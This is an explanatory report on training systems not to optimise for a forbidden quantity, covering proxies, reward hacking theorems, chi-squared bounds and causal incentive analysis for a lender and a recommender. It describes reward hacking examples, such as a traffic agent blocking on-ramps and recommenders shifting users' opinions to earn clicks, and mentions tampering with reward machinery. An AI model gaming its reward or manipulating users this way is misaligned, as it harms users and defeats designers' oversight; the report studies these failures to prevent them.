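# Training a System Not to Optimise for Something: Correlated Proxies, Negative Objectives and Invariance Tests

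## What it means to tell a system not to optimise for something

A negative objective is an instruction of the form "do the task, but do not optimise for X", where X is whatever the designer wants a system not to use, pursue or influence. Designers of learned systems often give such instructions. A bank might want a model to predict who will repay a loan without using the applicant's nationality. A news site might want to recommend articles that people will read without changing their political views. OpenAI's advertising principles, published in January 2026, include a negative objective for its chatbot: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

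An instruction not to optimise for something is hard to turn into training. Most learned systems cannot read the instruction. A language model can, but whether it complies still depends on its training. Training uses data and a score, and neither offers an obvious way to express what the system should not optimise for.

### Rewards, data and proxies

A learned system is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training algorithm sets without anyone writing the system's rules by hand. In supervised learning, the developer supplies past cases with their outcomes, such as old loan applications and records of who repaid, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters in small steps to bring the formula's predictions closer to those outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring actions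 more frequent. The score that training pushes a system to increase is its reward. The term strictly belongs to reinforcement learning, but it can also be used for accuracy in supervised learning, which plays the same role.

The algorithm receives only the size of the reward, with no record of whether the system earned it in a way the designer would accept. The reward does not distinguish between two strategies that earn the same amount, however differently a person would judge them.

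The reward is also nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another because the two correlate. A bank cannot observe creditworthiness, so it uses missed payments. A news site cannot observe interest, so it counts clicks. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the idea exact. Take a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of choosing actions, such as typical human driving. A proxy reward is then one whose correlation r with the true reward is above zero, across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way the designer did not want, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) states the matching test. A policy π that training has optimised for the proxy is hacking it when

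$$J(\pi, R_{\text{true}}) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R_{\text{true}}),$$

where J is the reward a policy earns on average. In words, the designer would have done better to keep the ordinary behaviour.

The correlation in this definition is known to hold only for the behaviour on which it was measured. A click may be good evidence of interest when a site's editors pick the articles, but poor evidence once a heavily trained recommender picks them.

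### A lender and a recommender

In lending, the thing a system is told not to optimise for can be a piece of information, such as an applicant's nationality. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023), the conditions for getting credit must not discriminate against legal residents of the Union on grounds of nationality, though lenders may offer different conditions where objective criteria justify them. The directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023). Suppose a lender trains a model on income, debts, employer, address and nationality. If repayment rates in the old data differed between nationalities, for whatever reason, nationality may help predict repayment, and the model will then learn to use it. Granting or refusing a loan changes nobody's nationality, so the objection is to the model's use of that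 information.

For the recommender, X is an effect the system has on its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a recommender whose reward is its accuracy in predicting what users will click. It can raise that accuracy by predicting better, but also by changing the users, or driving some of them away, until those who remain are easier to predict. The designer cares which method the system uses but has specified only the goal. The objection here is to the system changing users' opinions. It can still have information about those opinions, since a site can hardly recommend political commentary well without some.

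*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives several reasons why writing a better reward, one that scores opinions properly, can be impossible or unwise. There may be no defensible ranking of political views, or it may be unethical to build one into a product. In other settings the obstacle is legal, since a trading system whose reward depended on moving an asset's price might be committing market manipulation. Krueger and colleagues add that putting a value on every possible means is intractable, and that learning the values from human feedback does not solve the problem, because a system can get better feedback by altering the people who give it.

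So the designer falls back on a prohibition, which is a different kind of instruction from the task. "Predict repayment" states a goal that a score can express, if imperfectly, while "Do not use nationality" restricts how the system reaches that goal. The system's logs don't contain the information needed to check whether it complied. For the lender, someone has to work out what it would have decided if the same applicant had held another passport. For the recommender, they have to work out what the user would have come to believe without it.

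### Seven readings of the instruction

A designer who says "do not optimise for X" could mean at least seven things.

The least demanding meaning is to leave X out of the reward. The lender's model is scored on predicting repayment, with no bonus or penalty related to nationality, and it can still use nationality as a predictor. The recommender is scored on clicks. But as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a system can still have an incentive to change X when the reward leaves it out, because X may affect something the reward includes. If users with firmer opinions click more predictably, the recommender can score higher by making opinions firmer. OpenAI's sentence about time spent in ChatGPT, taken literally, may mean only that time is left out of the reward. Time could still rise if the answers that people find most helpful also keep them longest.

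Another reading is to remove X from the inputs, so the lender deletes the nationality column before training. Article 18 of the same directive requires this for the "special categories" of data in EU data-protection law, which include health, religion and ethnic origin. It says the information used for a creditworthiness assessment "shall not include" them, though the European Parliament's summary weakens this ban to "does not have to include". Nationality is not one of the special categories, so a lender that deletes it is choosing deletion as a way to comply with Article 6. Deletion does much less for the recommender, because a system with no data on users' opinions can still change them and gain from doing so.

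A designer can instead penalise X by changing the reward from R to R − λM, where M is a measure of X and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If shifting a user's opinions by one unit brings in ten extra clicks, a recommender with λ = 5 still gains by shifting them and one with λ = 20 does not. The lender might penalise its model for any gap in approval rates between nationalities. A cap allows movement in X without penalty up to a limit and forbids it beyond that, so the lender might tolerate a gap of up to two percentage points. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) combines elements of both approaches. A model trained on past interactions estimates how far a proposed recommender would shift users' preferences, and shifts inside a "trust region" count as safe, such as those that users would have undergone anyway.

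Holding X constant is a stricter requirement. Any change in a user's opinions counts as a failure by the recommender, whatever the cause. This requirement places no constraint on the lender, because an applicant's nationality stays the same whatever the lender decides.

A negative objective can also mean that the system should have no incentive over X. A system has a control incentive over X if its action could raise its reward by changing X. Farquhar and colleagues remove this incentive from the recommender by computing its reward as though users' opinions had developed as they would have under some default behaviour, so changing those opinions doesn't increase the reward. The lender has no control incentive over nationality, but it could still be using nationality in every decision. A designer who took "no incentive" as the general meaning of a negative objective would therefore approve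 such a lender.

Finally, the designer may want outputs that are statistically independent of X. For the lender that means the same approval rate for every nationality:

$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{nationality} = a) = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{nationality} = b).$$

Under this reading, a recommender would show the same mix of articles to people of every political persuasion. Some editors would consider this fair, while others would say the system was failing to do its job of recommending.

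### Where the readings conflict

These are not seven strengths of one instruction. Some of them require opposite behaviour.

Suppose a reader opposes a new tram line in her city, and a news site has a careful article on traffic and costs that would change her mind. A recommender rewarded partly for keeping opinions constant does best by hiding the article from her, or by following it with others that undo its effect. It therefore has a control incentive over her opinions, which favours whatever she thought when she signed up. A recommender with no incentive over opinions can show her the article if she is likely to read it, because her change of mind does not affect its reward.

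Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that removing an incentive for a behaviour differs from prohibiting the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. In particular, having no incentive to change people's preferences is not the same as having an incentive to preserve them. They think the former is often preferable, because preferences should remain free to change in response to good arguments or evidence.

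Removing a system's incentive to change X does not limit side effects, which are changes in X that the system causes but that do not serve its reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example: the content that most interests a user, given his present views, may also be the content that would radicalise him. A recommender with no control incentive over his politics would still show it to him. Someone who objects to manipulation may accept that, but someone who cares about how many people end up radicalised will also want a cap or a penalty, and will have to specify which changes count against it.

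Telling a system not to optimise for X requires saying what X is, which is harder than it sounds. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects to treating the shift a user would undergo when shown random items as natural. Some users like the way a recommender has changed their tastes. To tell a welcome shift from an unwelcome one, the designer needs to know people's meta-preferences, their preferences about what to prefer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) more generally questions choosing any standard of optimal behaviour when the preferences behind it can legitimately change. If this doubt is justified, defining X may take as much work as specifying the task, which the prohibition was meant to avoid.

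For the lender, too, there is a conflict between hiding X and making outcomes independent of it. Suppose 1,000 people of nationality A and 1,000 of nationality B apply for a loan, and the lender looks only at whether their income clears a threshold. If 800 from A and 500 from B clear it, the lender approves 80% and 50%. Its decisions are not independent of nationality, even though it has not used nationality to make them. To approve 650 from each group, it would have to reject 150 people from A who clear the threshold and accept 150 from B who do not. Unless it stops using income, it needs to know each applicant's nationality to equalise the approval rates.

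Regulators also have to choose between these readings, and the United States recently changed its choice. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*), which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The amendment removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice with unequal results. According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, the new commentary covers neutral criteria only where they serve as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. The amendment took effect on 21 July 2026, and plaintiffs are contesting it in court (Legal 500, *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments*, 2026). The intention requirement matters for learned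 systems because a model can learn a stand-in for national origin during training without anyone at the bank intending it, and on its face the new wording would not cover that case.

### What the evidence has to answer

Choosing a reading defines what the designer is asking for. Whether training achieves it depends on the answers to three empirical and mathematical questions.

A prohibition on optimising for something can fail even when the designer has stated it explicitly and penalised violations. The prohibited factor can return through other things correlated with it. A lender that has deleted nationality from its data still has applicants' addresses and employers. A recommender that earns no reward for changing users' opinions is still rewarded for accuracy, which may go along with changing them.

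Krueger and colleagues draw a distinction that helps clarify what a test can show. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance, *revealed* if the learner would adopt the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. In their experiments, changing the training method without changing the scoring could be enough to reveal an incentive that the learner had previously shown no sign of having. So if a recommender leaves users' opinions alone throughout a trial, there may be no incentive for it to find, or it may have been too small, too briefly trained or too unlucky to find one. The designer cannot determine which from the trial alone.

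## Mathematical results: selecting for a reward also moves what is correlated with it

If X correlates with a reward, any process that selects for high reward will tend to move X too, even if the reward leaves X out. We can calculate how far X moves with simple arithmetic.

### The best of 100 candidates

Suppose a designer can choose among many candidate behaviours, each with a reward R and an amount of X. For the recommender, a candidate might be one way of ranking articles, where R is its accuracy in predicting clicks and X is how far it pushes readers' opinions in some direction. For the lender, a candidate might be one trained model, where R is its accuracy on past loans and X is how closely its decisions follow nationality. The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

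Let R and X each follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let their correlation be 0.4. Then X splits into a part that follows R and a part that does not:

$$X = 0.4R + \sqrt{0.84}\,Z,$$

where Z is also standard normal and is independent of R. (The variances add up as they should, since 0.16 + 0.84 = 1.)

The designer draws 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest R. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so R rises by about 2.51 standard deviations. Selecting by R leaves the average of Z at zero, so X rises by 0.4 × 2.51, or about 1.0 standard deviation. A candidate at that level has more X than about 84% of the pool, even though the reward does not include X.

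The effect grows with selection pressure, which is how strongly training or sampling favours high-scoring behaviour over typical behaviour. Selecting from 10 candidates raises X by 0.62, and selecting from 10,000 raises it by 1.54. Reinforcement learning also makes high-reward behaviour more frequent, although it does not draw a batch and keep one candidate, so it moves X in the same direction as long as the correlation holds.

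### A penalty on a noisy measure

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty. The designer can rarely observe X itself, so the penalty has to use a measure M, such as a survey of readers' opinions. Let M = X + E, where E is measurement noise with variance 1, independent of both R and X. The designer now keeps the best of 100 candidates by the score

$$S = R - kM.$$

When all the quantities are jointly normal, choosing the best of 100 by S raises any quantity Q by 2.51 × Cov(Q, S)/√Var(S). So the designer needs one variance and three covariances:

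$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = 1 - 0.8k + 2k^2$$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,S) = 1 - 0.4k, \quad \mathrm{Cov}(X,S) = 0.4 - k, \quad \mathrm{Cov}(M,S) = 0.4 - 2k$$

The covariance with the score reaches zero at k = 0.2 for M, but only at k = 0.4 for X. The extra k in the expression for M comes from the noise, which the penalty also pushes down.

With k = 0.2, the variance of S is 0.92 and its standard deviation is 0.959. X rises by 2.51 × 0.2/0.959, or about 0.52. With k = 0.4 the variance is exactly 1, so R rises by 2.51 × 0.84, or about 2.11. The full results, in standard deviations of R and X, are:

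| Penalty weight k | Change in R | Change in X | Change in noise E | Change in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.51 | +1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
| 0.2 | +2.41 | +0.52 | −0.52 | 0 |
| 0.4 | +2.11 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the middle row, M does not change even though X rises by half a standard deviation, because the selection also favours candidates whose noise is low by the same amount. To keep X constant, the designer has to let M fall by a full unit, which looks like overcorrection, and accept a smaller gain in R. Part of that loss comes from the noise. With an exact measure of X, the designer could keep X constant and gain about 2.30 in R instead of 2.11.

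The designer can't find the right k from data on R and M alone. Those data give a covariance of 0.4 and a variance for M of 2. X stays put when

$$k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M) - \mathrm{Var}(E)}.$$

If M had no noise, the right weight would be 0.2. If half the variance of M is noise, the right weight is 0.4. The records of R and M look identical in the two cases, but measuring each candidate twice can distinguish them, because the covariance between the two readings equals the variance of X. This works only if the two errors are independent of each other, and the formula itself also requires the errors to be independent of the reward.

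### A cap on the same measure

A designer might consider a cap safer than a penalty because it doesn't require choosing a weight. Suppose the designer rejects every candidate with M above zero and keeps the one with the highest R among the rest. The cap is binding if it excludes a candidate that would otherwise have won.

A candidate with reward r has an expected X of 0.4r before anyone measures it, with variance 0.84. The reading m then moves that estimate part of the way towards m:

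$$E[X \mid r, m] = 0.4r + \frac{0.84}{1.84}(m - 0.4r) \approx 0.22r + 0.46m.$$

When the measure reads zero, the expected X is zero for a candidate of average reward but 0.54 for a candidate whose reward is 2.5, so the expected error for the second candidate is −0.54. High-reward candidates tend to have high X, so those that stay within the cap tend to be the ones whose X the measure understates.

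The cap still lowers X compared with no cap, because it rejects many candidates with a lot of X. But it makes M least reliable for the candidates that win. The problem is worse when M's errors are systematic. If the survey asks about national parties but not local issues, a recommender under a cap can keep whatever accuracy it gains from changing readers' minds about a tram line.

### Goodhart's law and the forbidden quantity

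The failure of M is an instance of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) traces the law to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, selecting on a proxy also selects for its errors, as the penalty did. In the extremal variant, very high values of the proxy occur in unusual circumstances, where its normal relation to the goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, because the two were correlated without one causing the other. In the adversarial variant, other people learn what the proxy is and adapt to it for their own ends, as loan applicants might if they knew which employers a lender favoured.

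All four describe a correlation that the designer relied on and lost. In the best-of-100 example, X rises for the opposite reason, because a correlation between R and X that the designer did not want persisted. A forbidden quantity can thus cause trouble both when its correlation with the reward survives selection and when its correlation with the measure weakens. Most of the published theorems concern an imperfect reward, and each has to be adapted somewhat before it applies to a forbidden X.

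### Attributes that the objective leaves out

The best-of-100 example has a fixed pool of candidates, but training can produce behaviour that nobody has sampled. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a system that is not limited to a fixed pool. In its model, people value L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The system optimises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

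Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. To prove this, suppose one of those attributes were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute included in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the system would not have finished optimising.

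Their example is a recommender whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four attributes' values can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, maximising the proxy gives about 7.07 to each of those two and nothing to the others, which lowers the total to 14.1.

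A second theorem gives conditions under which such optimisation eventually drives true value below any given level, whatever optimisation algorithm the system uses. The main condition, compactness, means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. The other is that some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.

Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm depends on how far the neglected attribute can fall. Suppose there are two goods, x and y, with true value x + y, and they must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 without going below zero. A system that maximises x alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. Someone who started at (3, 3), with a value of 6, ends up worse off, but someone who started at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off, although compactness holds in both cases. The condition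 is too strong because it excludes every measure of value with a floor, and optimising a proxy can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

He proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Combined with the first theorem, this implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The argument does not establish how soon the loss arrives, and I find no comparable result for the short run.

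The model applies to a forbidden effect if the designer can restate the effect's absence as a good that competes with the task. Leaving readers' opinions alone is such a good if it reduces clicks, and optimising a proxy that omits this good will sacrifice it. The model does not apply to the lender's use of nationality, because that is a way of reaching decisions, not a resource the lender could use up.

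Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the system holds every unmentioned attribute exactly constant, gains in a suitably chosen proxy are gains in true value. They concede that this is hard to require when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Requiring it for a single named X is easier, but the designer still has to measure X accurately. Neth discusses the more modest remedy of stopping optimisation once things start to get worse. A designer who relied on M to decide when to stop would never stop in the k = 0.2 case.

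### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues look for proxies that would be safe however hard a system optimised them. Their test is stricter than the comparison with a base policy. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, because switching between those policies would raise one and lower the other.

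One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it.

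That safety disappears once the robot can randomise, because the second proxy and the owner can then rank two policies in opposite orders. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, when all policies are considered, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because average reward is linear, so a policy that tosses a coin to choose between two behaviours earns the average of their rewards.

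The argument is simplest for policies that can randomise once, at the start. Suppose two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Consider blends that play the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Under each reward, any policy π ties with some blend. If π ties with the blend at λ = 0.6 under the first reward and at λ = 0.3 under the second, then the blend at λ = 0.45 is worse than π under the first and better under the second, which contradicts the assumption. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies identically.

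The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. But for a finite set of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, provided that the policies do not all behave alike. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, since it counts reversals that would probably never come up in training. For example, it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would rank solving climate change badly, because a robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

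The theorem applies to a forbidden effect X if the proxy is the task reward and the true reward is the task reward minus a penalty for X. Unless the penalty leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, the set of all policies includes some change that raises the task reward but lowers the true reward, so leaving X out of the reward is not guaranteed to be harmless.

A rule against using forbidden information does not fit the same framework, because rewards in it are linear. Suppose one lending model approves only applicants of nationality A, another approves only those of nationality B, and a reward summed over individual decisions gives both models the same penalty for discriminating. A lender that tossed a fair coin to choose between the models for each applicant would approve everyone with probability one half, whatever their nationality, but by linearity it would still receive the full penalty.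 No reward of this form can therefore penalise dependence on nationality as such. A penalty on the gap in approval rates can, because the designer computes it from the whole set of decisions.

### Writing a complete reward, or patching a bad one

If omissions are dangerous, a designer could try to write a reward that omits nothing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a lower bound on the information this would take for a system that fully optimises whatever reward it receives:

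$$\text{bits required} \;\ge\; \frac{D}{p}.$$

Here p is the best chance a capable system has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows with the gap between the designer's safety threshold and the value of optimising an arbitrary goal. If the threshold is 0.5, the value of optimising an arbitrary goal is 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits.

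The bound makes the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. A second theorem relaxes this by letting the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be too demanding to meet, but people's values surely have more structure than either theorem allows.

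The result concerns an imperfect reward. For a forbidden X, a more useful point is the paper's passing remark that a designer can typically patch a reward to rule out a failure once someone has identified it, but cannot list all the failures in advance. A negative objective is a patch of this kind for the X that the designer thought of.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) automates the patching. Its method trains a system on the flawed proxy, collects preferences between the system's behaviour and that of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the proxy. Where the proxy and the preferences disagree, training favours lowering the score of the rejected behaviour over raising the score of the preferred one. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed far fewer preferences than learning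 a reward from scratch. However, these preferences came from a simulated judge. Human judges can repair a reward only for an X that they notice and dislike, and they tend to reward some forbidden quantities, such as flattery.

### Staying close to known behaviour

A designer who cannot list everything that might go wrong can instead limit how far training moves the system from behaviour that was acceptable. *Correlated Proxies* gives a guarantee for this approach that depends on r, the proxy's correlation with the true reward under the base policy.

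In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. A system trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, which kept the motorway moving but left the cars on the ramps stationary. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation measured on human driving did not apply to the system's behaviour.

The guarantee needs a measure of how far the new policy π has moved. The occupancy measure μ of a policy is the share of its time, with later steps counting for less, that it spends in each combination of situation and action. The chi-squared divergence compares two occupancy measures:

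$$\chi^2 = E_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_{\pi}}{\mu_{\text{base}}} - 1\right].$$

It is zero if the policies behave identically, and it becomes large if the new policy often does things that were rare before. Let ΔP and ΔT be the changes in average proxy and true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then, provided that the new policy does nothing the base policy never did,

$$\Delta T \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

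The derivation splits the proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with that reward, much as the best-of-100 example split X. Some of the gain in the proxy may come from the remainder, but the amount is limited because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any quantity can shift by at most √χ² standard deviations.

The recommended training objective, which follows from the bound, is the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is larger when the correlation is weaker. Developers who train language models on human preferences commonly penalise divergence between the probabilities of individual actions instead. Small differences in action can add up over many steps. In a simulator of insulin treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step ended with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

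The experiments support the distinction. In the insulin simulator, the proxy emphasised the cost of insulin, while the true reward was the patient's health. The base policy scored −72.6 (in thousands) on the true reward, and training on the proxy alone lowered this to −599. The usual penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the base policy. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward itself. Both penalised results use the best penalty weight, which the experimenters chose by looking at the true reward, something a designer could not do in practice.

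The guarantee can also be very loose. Choosing the best of 100 candidates gives χ² ≈ 49.3. If the true reward has a correlation of 0.4 with the proxy, the bound guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 9.8 standard deviations, whereas in the normally distributed example it would rise by 1.0. The bound is this loose because it has to cover every possible relation between the proxy and the true reward, including cases where the candidates that score highest on the proxy have very low true reward.

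The theorem covers an imperfect reward, but its key step applies to any forbidden effect. If training keeps √χ² below 0.5, the average of any X, measured or not, can move by at most half a standard deviation. A penalty on M doesn't guarantee this. However, the bound only limits movement away from the base policy, so it is useful only if the base policy's behaviour is acceptable. If a recommender starts from an editor's selection, staying close to it may be what the designer wants. But a lending system that starts from the decisions of loan officers who held nationality against applicants would preserve the practice it was meant to stop.

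### Training against every sufficiently correlated reward

*Correlated Proxies* takes one proxy and limits how hard the system optimises it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* instead considers every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference behaviour, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}_r} J(\pi, R).$$

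The inner minimum has an exact solution. Apart from what the correlation forces it to be, the worst reward is low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy did. Substituting it gives a bound in the same units as before:

$$\Delta T \;\ge\; r\,\Delta P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\Delta P)^2}.$$

For the best of 100 candidates with r = 0.4, this limits the possible loss to 5.0 standard deviations instead of 9.8. The tighter limit is still far from a guarantee of improvement, but it requires no extra assumptions about the reward.

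In simulators of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin treatment, among others, the resulting policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with the earlier chi-squared penalty, and similar true rewards. The worst-case advantage is partly due to the method training for worst-case reward. The method also needs a value for r, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. The experimenters tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin treatment.

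They also found a practical flaw in the earlier method. Both methods use a neural network to estimate how far a policy has moved from the reference behaviour. The original implementation trained this network too little, so the penalty was based on an underestimate of the departure, which is the same problem as with the noisy M. The policies still visited situations that the reference policy rarely or never reached. Training the network for longer reduced these visits.

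A variant of the method comes closer to handling a forbidden X. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and trains against the worst weights consistent with the correlation. A designer could include "opinions left unchanged" as a feature without deciding how much it matters, which avoids the choice of k, but would still have to think of the feature beforehand and measure it. When the experimenters evaluated policies on features absent from training, such as the political cost of pandemic restrictions, the variant lost much of its advantage. The general method, which assumes no list of features, did about as well as before.

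## Causal theory: removing the incentive instead of penalising the result

A penalty on X, or a limit on how far training moves a system, restrains changes in X whatever their cause. Causal theory is used instead to work out whether changing X helps the system earn its reward. If it does, the designer can change how the reward is calculated so that it no longer helps. For example, if X is readers' opinions, a recommender trained on the new reward may still change them, but doing so doesn't increase its reward.

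### Drawing a decision as a diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. A decision node, usually drawn as a square, stands for the system's choice of action. A utility node, usually a diamond, stands for the reward. Chance nodes, usually circles, stand for all other quantities. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and arrows into the decision node show what the system observes before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

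Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a recommender this way. A user's original opinions feed a model of those opinions, which the recommender observes when it chooses posts. The posts affect clicks directly. They also affect the user's later opinions, which affect clicks in turn:

$$\text{posts} \to \text{influenced opinions} \to \text{clicks}.$$

The drawing records only what affects what. To calculate anything, the designer gives each chance and utility node a function that sets its value from its incoming arrows and some random noise. The designer leaves the decision node's function unspecified, because training supplies it as a policy.

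Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recommender chooses between a balanced and an alarmist article about a new tram line, and the site later sends the reader one follow-up. She clicks on the balanced article with probability 0.5 and on the alarmist one with probability 0.4. But the alarmist headline hardens her opinions even if she does not click, and this raises the probability that she clicks on the follow-up from 0.5 to 0.9. The balanced article therefore yields 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks on average, and the alarmist one yields 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. A recommender rewarded for clicks will learn to show the alarmist article, although fewer people click on it and opinions are not part of the reward.

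### Testing for a control incentive

Under an early definition, from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), a system has an incentive to control X if it would gain from being able to set X at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this overstates a system's incentives. A chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. Their replacement definition also requires that the system's action can affect X. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, and it is the exact form of the control incentive defined earlier in this report.

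Let U be the total reward and let d be some alternative action. Write U with the subscript X_d for the reward when the system acts as it normally would but X takes the value it would have had under d. There is a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy π* and given what the system observes, some d makes a difference:

$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U].$$

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in an introductory post on incentives, explain this by imagining two copies of the system's decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to the reward, the system has a control incentive over X. In the tram example, the recommender's best choice is the alarmist article, which earns 1.3. If the reader saw that article but held the opinions she would have had after the balanced one, the article would earn 0.4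 + 0.5 = 0.9. The recommender therefore gains 0.4 through her opinions.

Nobody needs these numbers to check whether such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over X exactly when it contains a directed path

$$\text{action} \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to \text{reward}.$$

One half of the proof covers diagrams with no path from the action through X to the reward. If no path leads from the action to X, changing the action does not change X. If no path leads from X to the reward, changing X does not change the reward. In both cases, the two sides of the definition are equal, so there is no incentive. The other half shows that for any diagram with such a path, one can choose functions at the nodes so that the incentive exists.

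So a missing path rules out the incentive, but a path shows only that the incentive could exist. The test also does not measure how strong the incentive is. In the recommender's diagram, the user's influenced opinions lie on a path from posts to clicks, but her original opinions do not, because the recommender cannot change what she thought before it acted.

The path test does not cover the lender's use of nationality, because no loan decision can change an applicant's nationality. Everitt and colleagues use a separate concept, the response incentive, for information that every optimal policy would respond to, and they connect it with causal definitions of discrimination.

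### Delicate state

Everitt and colleagues propose cutting the path between the user's opinions and the recommender's reward. A separately trained model predicts which posts the user would have clicked on with her original opinions, and the reward is the number of predicted clicks. The recommender is still rewarded for choosing posts she would like, but no longer for changing her mind. However, if developers train the model on people whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, those changes will affect the predictions, which should reflect the user's original opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict clicks on each post as if the site had offered that post alone. Such data would be scarce, because most sites show people many posts in a row.

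Farquhar and colleagues extend this remedy to what they call delicate state, which is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate action on it can easily do harm). Political opinions are subtle because nobody has a defensible ranking of them. The machinery that computes the reward can be subtle because, although a designer can write a penalty for tampering with it, the machinery may not apply that penalty after the tampering. A designer may also leave something out of the reward to keep roles separate, much as a society may ask judges to apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

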